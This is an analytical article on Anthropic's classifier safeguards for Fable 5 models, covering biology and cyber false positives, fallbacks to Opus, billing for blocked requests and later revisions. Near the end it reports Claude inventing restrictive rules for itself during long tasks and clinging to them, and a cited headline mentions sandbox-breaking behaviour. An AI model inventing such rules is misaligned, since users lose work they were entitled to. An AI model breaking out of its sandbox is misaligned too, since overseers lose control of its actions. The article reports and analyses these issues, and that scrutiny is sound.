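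A chemist choosing a product would still want to see it, because 93.18% is the score for the pair of models rather than Fable 5 alone. The two methods gave nearly the same score on Vals AI's overall index, 75.14% and 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have missed the problem.

Testers had to do extra work to separate the two models' results, because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

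Data retention caused another problem. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and find false positives. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored those questions.

### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic published a revision of the biology filter in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work, which took several weeks:

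1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on that data.
5. They checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research while allowing more harmless ones.

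Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

In Anthropic's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The effect on all fallbacks depends on how many of them concern biology. If, hypothetically, biology caused 60% of fallbacks in a chat product and 10% in a coding tool, the revision would remove 51% of all fallbacks in the chat product but only 8.5% in the coding tool, where most programmers would hardly notice the change.

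A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 biology requests should be blocked. The launch classifier flags 900 requests, and two possible replacements each flag 135, 85% fewer.

| | Correctly blocked, out of 100 | Wrongly blocked, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch classifier | 99 | 801 |
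| Replacement that distinguishes better | 97 | 38 |
| Launch classifier with a higher threshold | 70 | 65 |

Both replacements would justify the same announcement, but one misses 30 dangerous requests and the other misses 3. Readers can't tell them apart without miss rates from before and after the change, measured on the same requests, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give any. Its diagram shows the classifier's boundary moving to block less of the safety margin, but raising the threshold would have the same effect.

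The classifier probably did improve somewhat, because the team rewrote the rules and retrained it instead of only adjusting a threshold. But much of the 85% may come from deciding to allow subjects that the launch filter blocked on purpose.

Anthropic has also described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less than 85%, because requests from professional researchers still trigger the filter.

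Anthropic installed the revision on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a while, the same question about a blood test could get an answer from Fable 5 on one platform and from Opus 5 on another.

### Who pays for a blocked request

A false positive can cost money as well as waste time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the billing rules that applied to Fable 5 and 5.1 in the autumn.

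| When the block happens | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|
| Before any output, for biology, distillation or advanced AI development | The blocked request |
| Before any output, for other subjects, including cybersecurity | Nothing |
| After the answer has started | The input and the part of the answer already produced, at Fable's rates |
| When Opus then answers | The Opus answer, charged separately at the Opus rate |

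Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a developer sent 100,000 tokens of documents and a classifier stopped the answer after 1,000 tokens, the developer would pay $1.05 for the unfinished answer. They would also pay for the Opus answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for stored text that Opus has to process again.

Anthropic says it charges for some early blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If blocks were free, an attacker could try thousands of wordings without paying. Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects where it says its false positive rates are lowest, which suggests that false positives remain more common in cybersecurity. Charging attackers is reasonable, but the policy also charges honest customers for Anthropic's mistakes. Refunding confirmed false positives would remove most of that unfairness, though Anthropic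 would have to review complaints.

The classifiers check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services as well as the user's messages, so something the user didn't write may trigger a block. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they decide whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

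Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished answer, so the bank's software would need to read the stop reason and show the customer a useful message.

### From September to December

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, included the first large change to the cyber filter since July. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the change addressed a major complaint from developers. The founder of one company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

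Anthropic also said the change reduced false positives by 60%. Part of that reduction comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. The July policy called for blocking searches for flaws that other models couldn't easily find, so those blocks were correct at the time. Removing them makes the product more useful but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The baseline for the comparison is also probably the stricter July classifier, so some of the improvement may only reverse the increase in false positives that classifier caused.

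Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If every block belonged to one of those two subjects, cybersecurity would have accounted for roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

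Some ordinary security requests still fall back to another model. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to harden an application went to Opus 4.8. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but hardening was also the type of work models refused most often in Scale's study of student defenders.

For professionals, the main change is verified access. In August, biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models, although the first participants had joined the new Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The programme gives approved users a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, but keeps the restrictions on other subjects. By November, Anthropic had recently expanded both this programme and its cyber equivalent,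 and organisations could apply to either, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cyber programme now has three tiers and includes Mythos models.

The hidden safeguards became an issue again in late November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, who works on product and community communication at Anthropic, denied this and said the company had removed the hidden safeguards on 10 June. He blamed some of the complaints on excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. As a temporary fix, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to review those rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

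Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Arbus also said Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research. He said this was different from secretly spoiling a user's work, and noted that the excessive caution also appeared in Opus 5.5, which had not had the same change in training. But a user who gets a bad result can't easily tell whether it came from a deliberate limit or an ordinary mistake.

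Some of the evidence against Anthropic is weak. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that asking a chatbot why it failed proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. The June episode probably damaged that trust further, because Anthropic had said it was hiding a safeguard, which gave users a reason to suspect it of hiding another.

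### The case for launching early

Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by saying that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. The revised classifier arrived 58 days after launch, which supports this. Waiting for it could have kept programmers from using the model for about two months because of a problem in biology. Biologists whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 still had what had been Anthropic's best public model until the launch.

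Anthropic also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false positive is usually a nuisance. In September it reported five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), a HotHardware news article, describes one from May. A user connected to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Such requests look much like legitimate research, so the case supports filtering professional virology. It is weaker evidence for blocking questions about symptoms, especially since Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged this request before Fable 5 was released.

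The anonymous biologist thinks that Anthropic executed its approach badly and that public evidence poorly supports its claims about biological risk. They also fear that regulators might treat Fable 5's launch filter as a standard for every later model, which would slow the search for new treatments. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's tests to judge how much Fable 5 could help an attacker. But launching with a narrower filter would have been safe only if those tests overstated the danger or the narrow filter worked well.

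Anthropic had options besides delaying the launch or banning nearly all biology. It could have run the new classifier silently on Opus traffic before launch, had experts label a sample of the flags, and exempted the most common health questions first. Even a few exemptions, such as explaining a routine blood test, would have spared many users from being flagged without allowing virology questions.

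The need for speed is also a poor excuse for the hidden safeguards. Anthropic made the same argument for them and abandoned it within days. The argument would be easier to assess for the biology filter if Anthropic published how many dangerous requests the June and August classifiers each caught on the same test set. If the August version caught just as many, blocking health questions for two months gave engineers time but added little protection.
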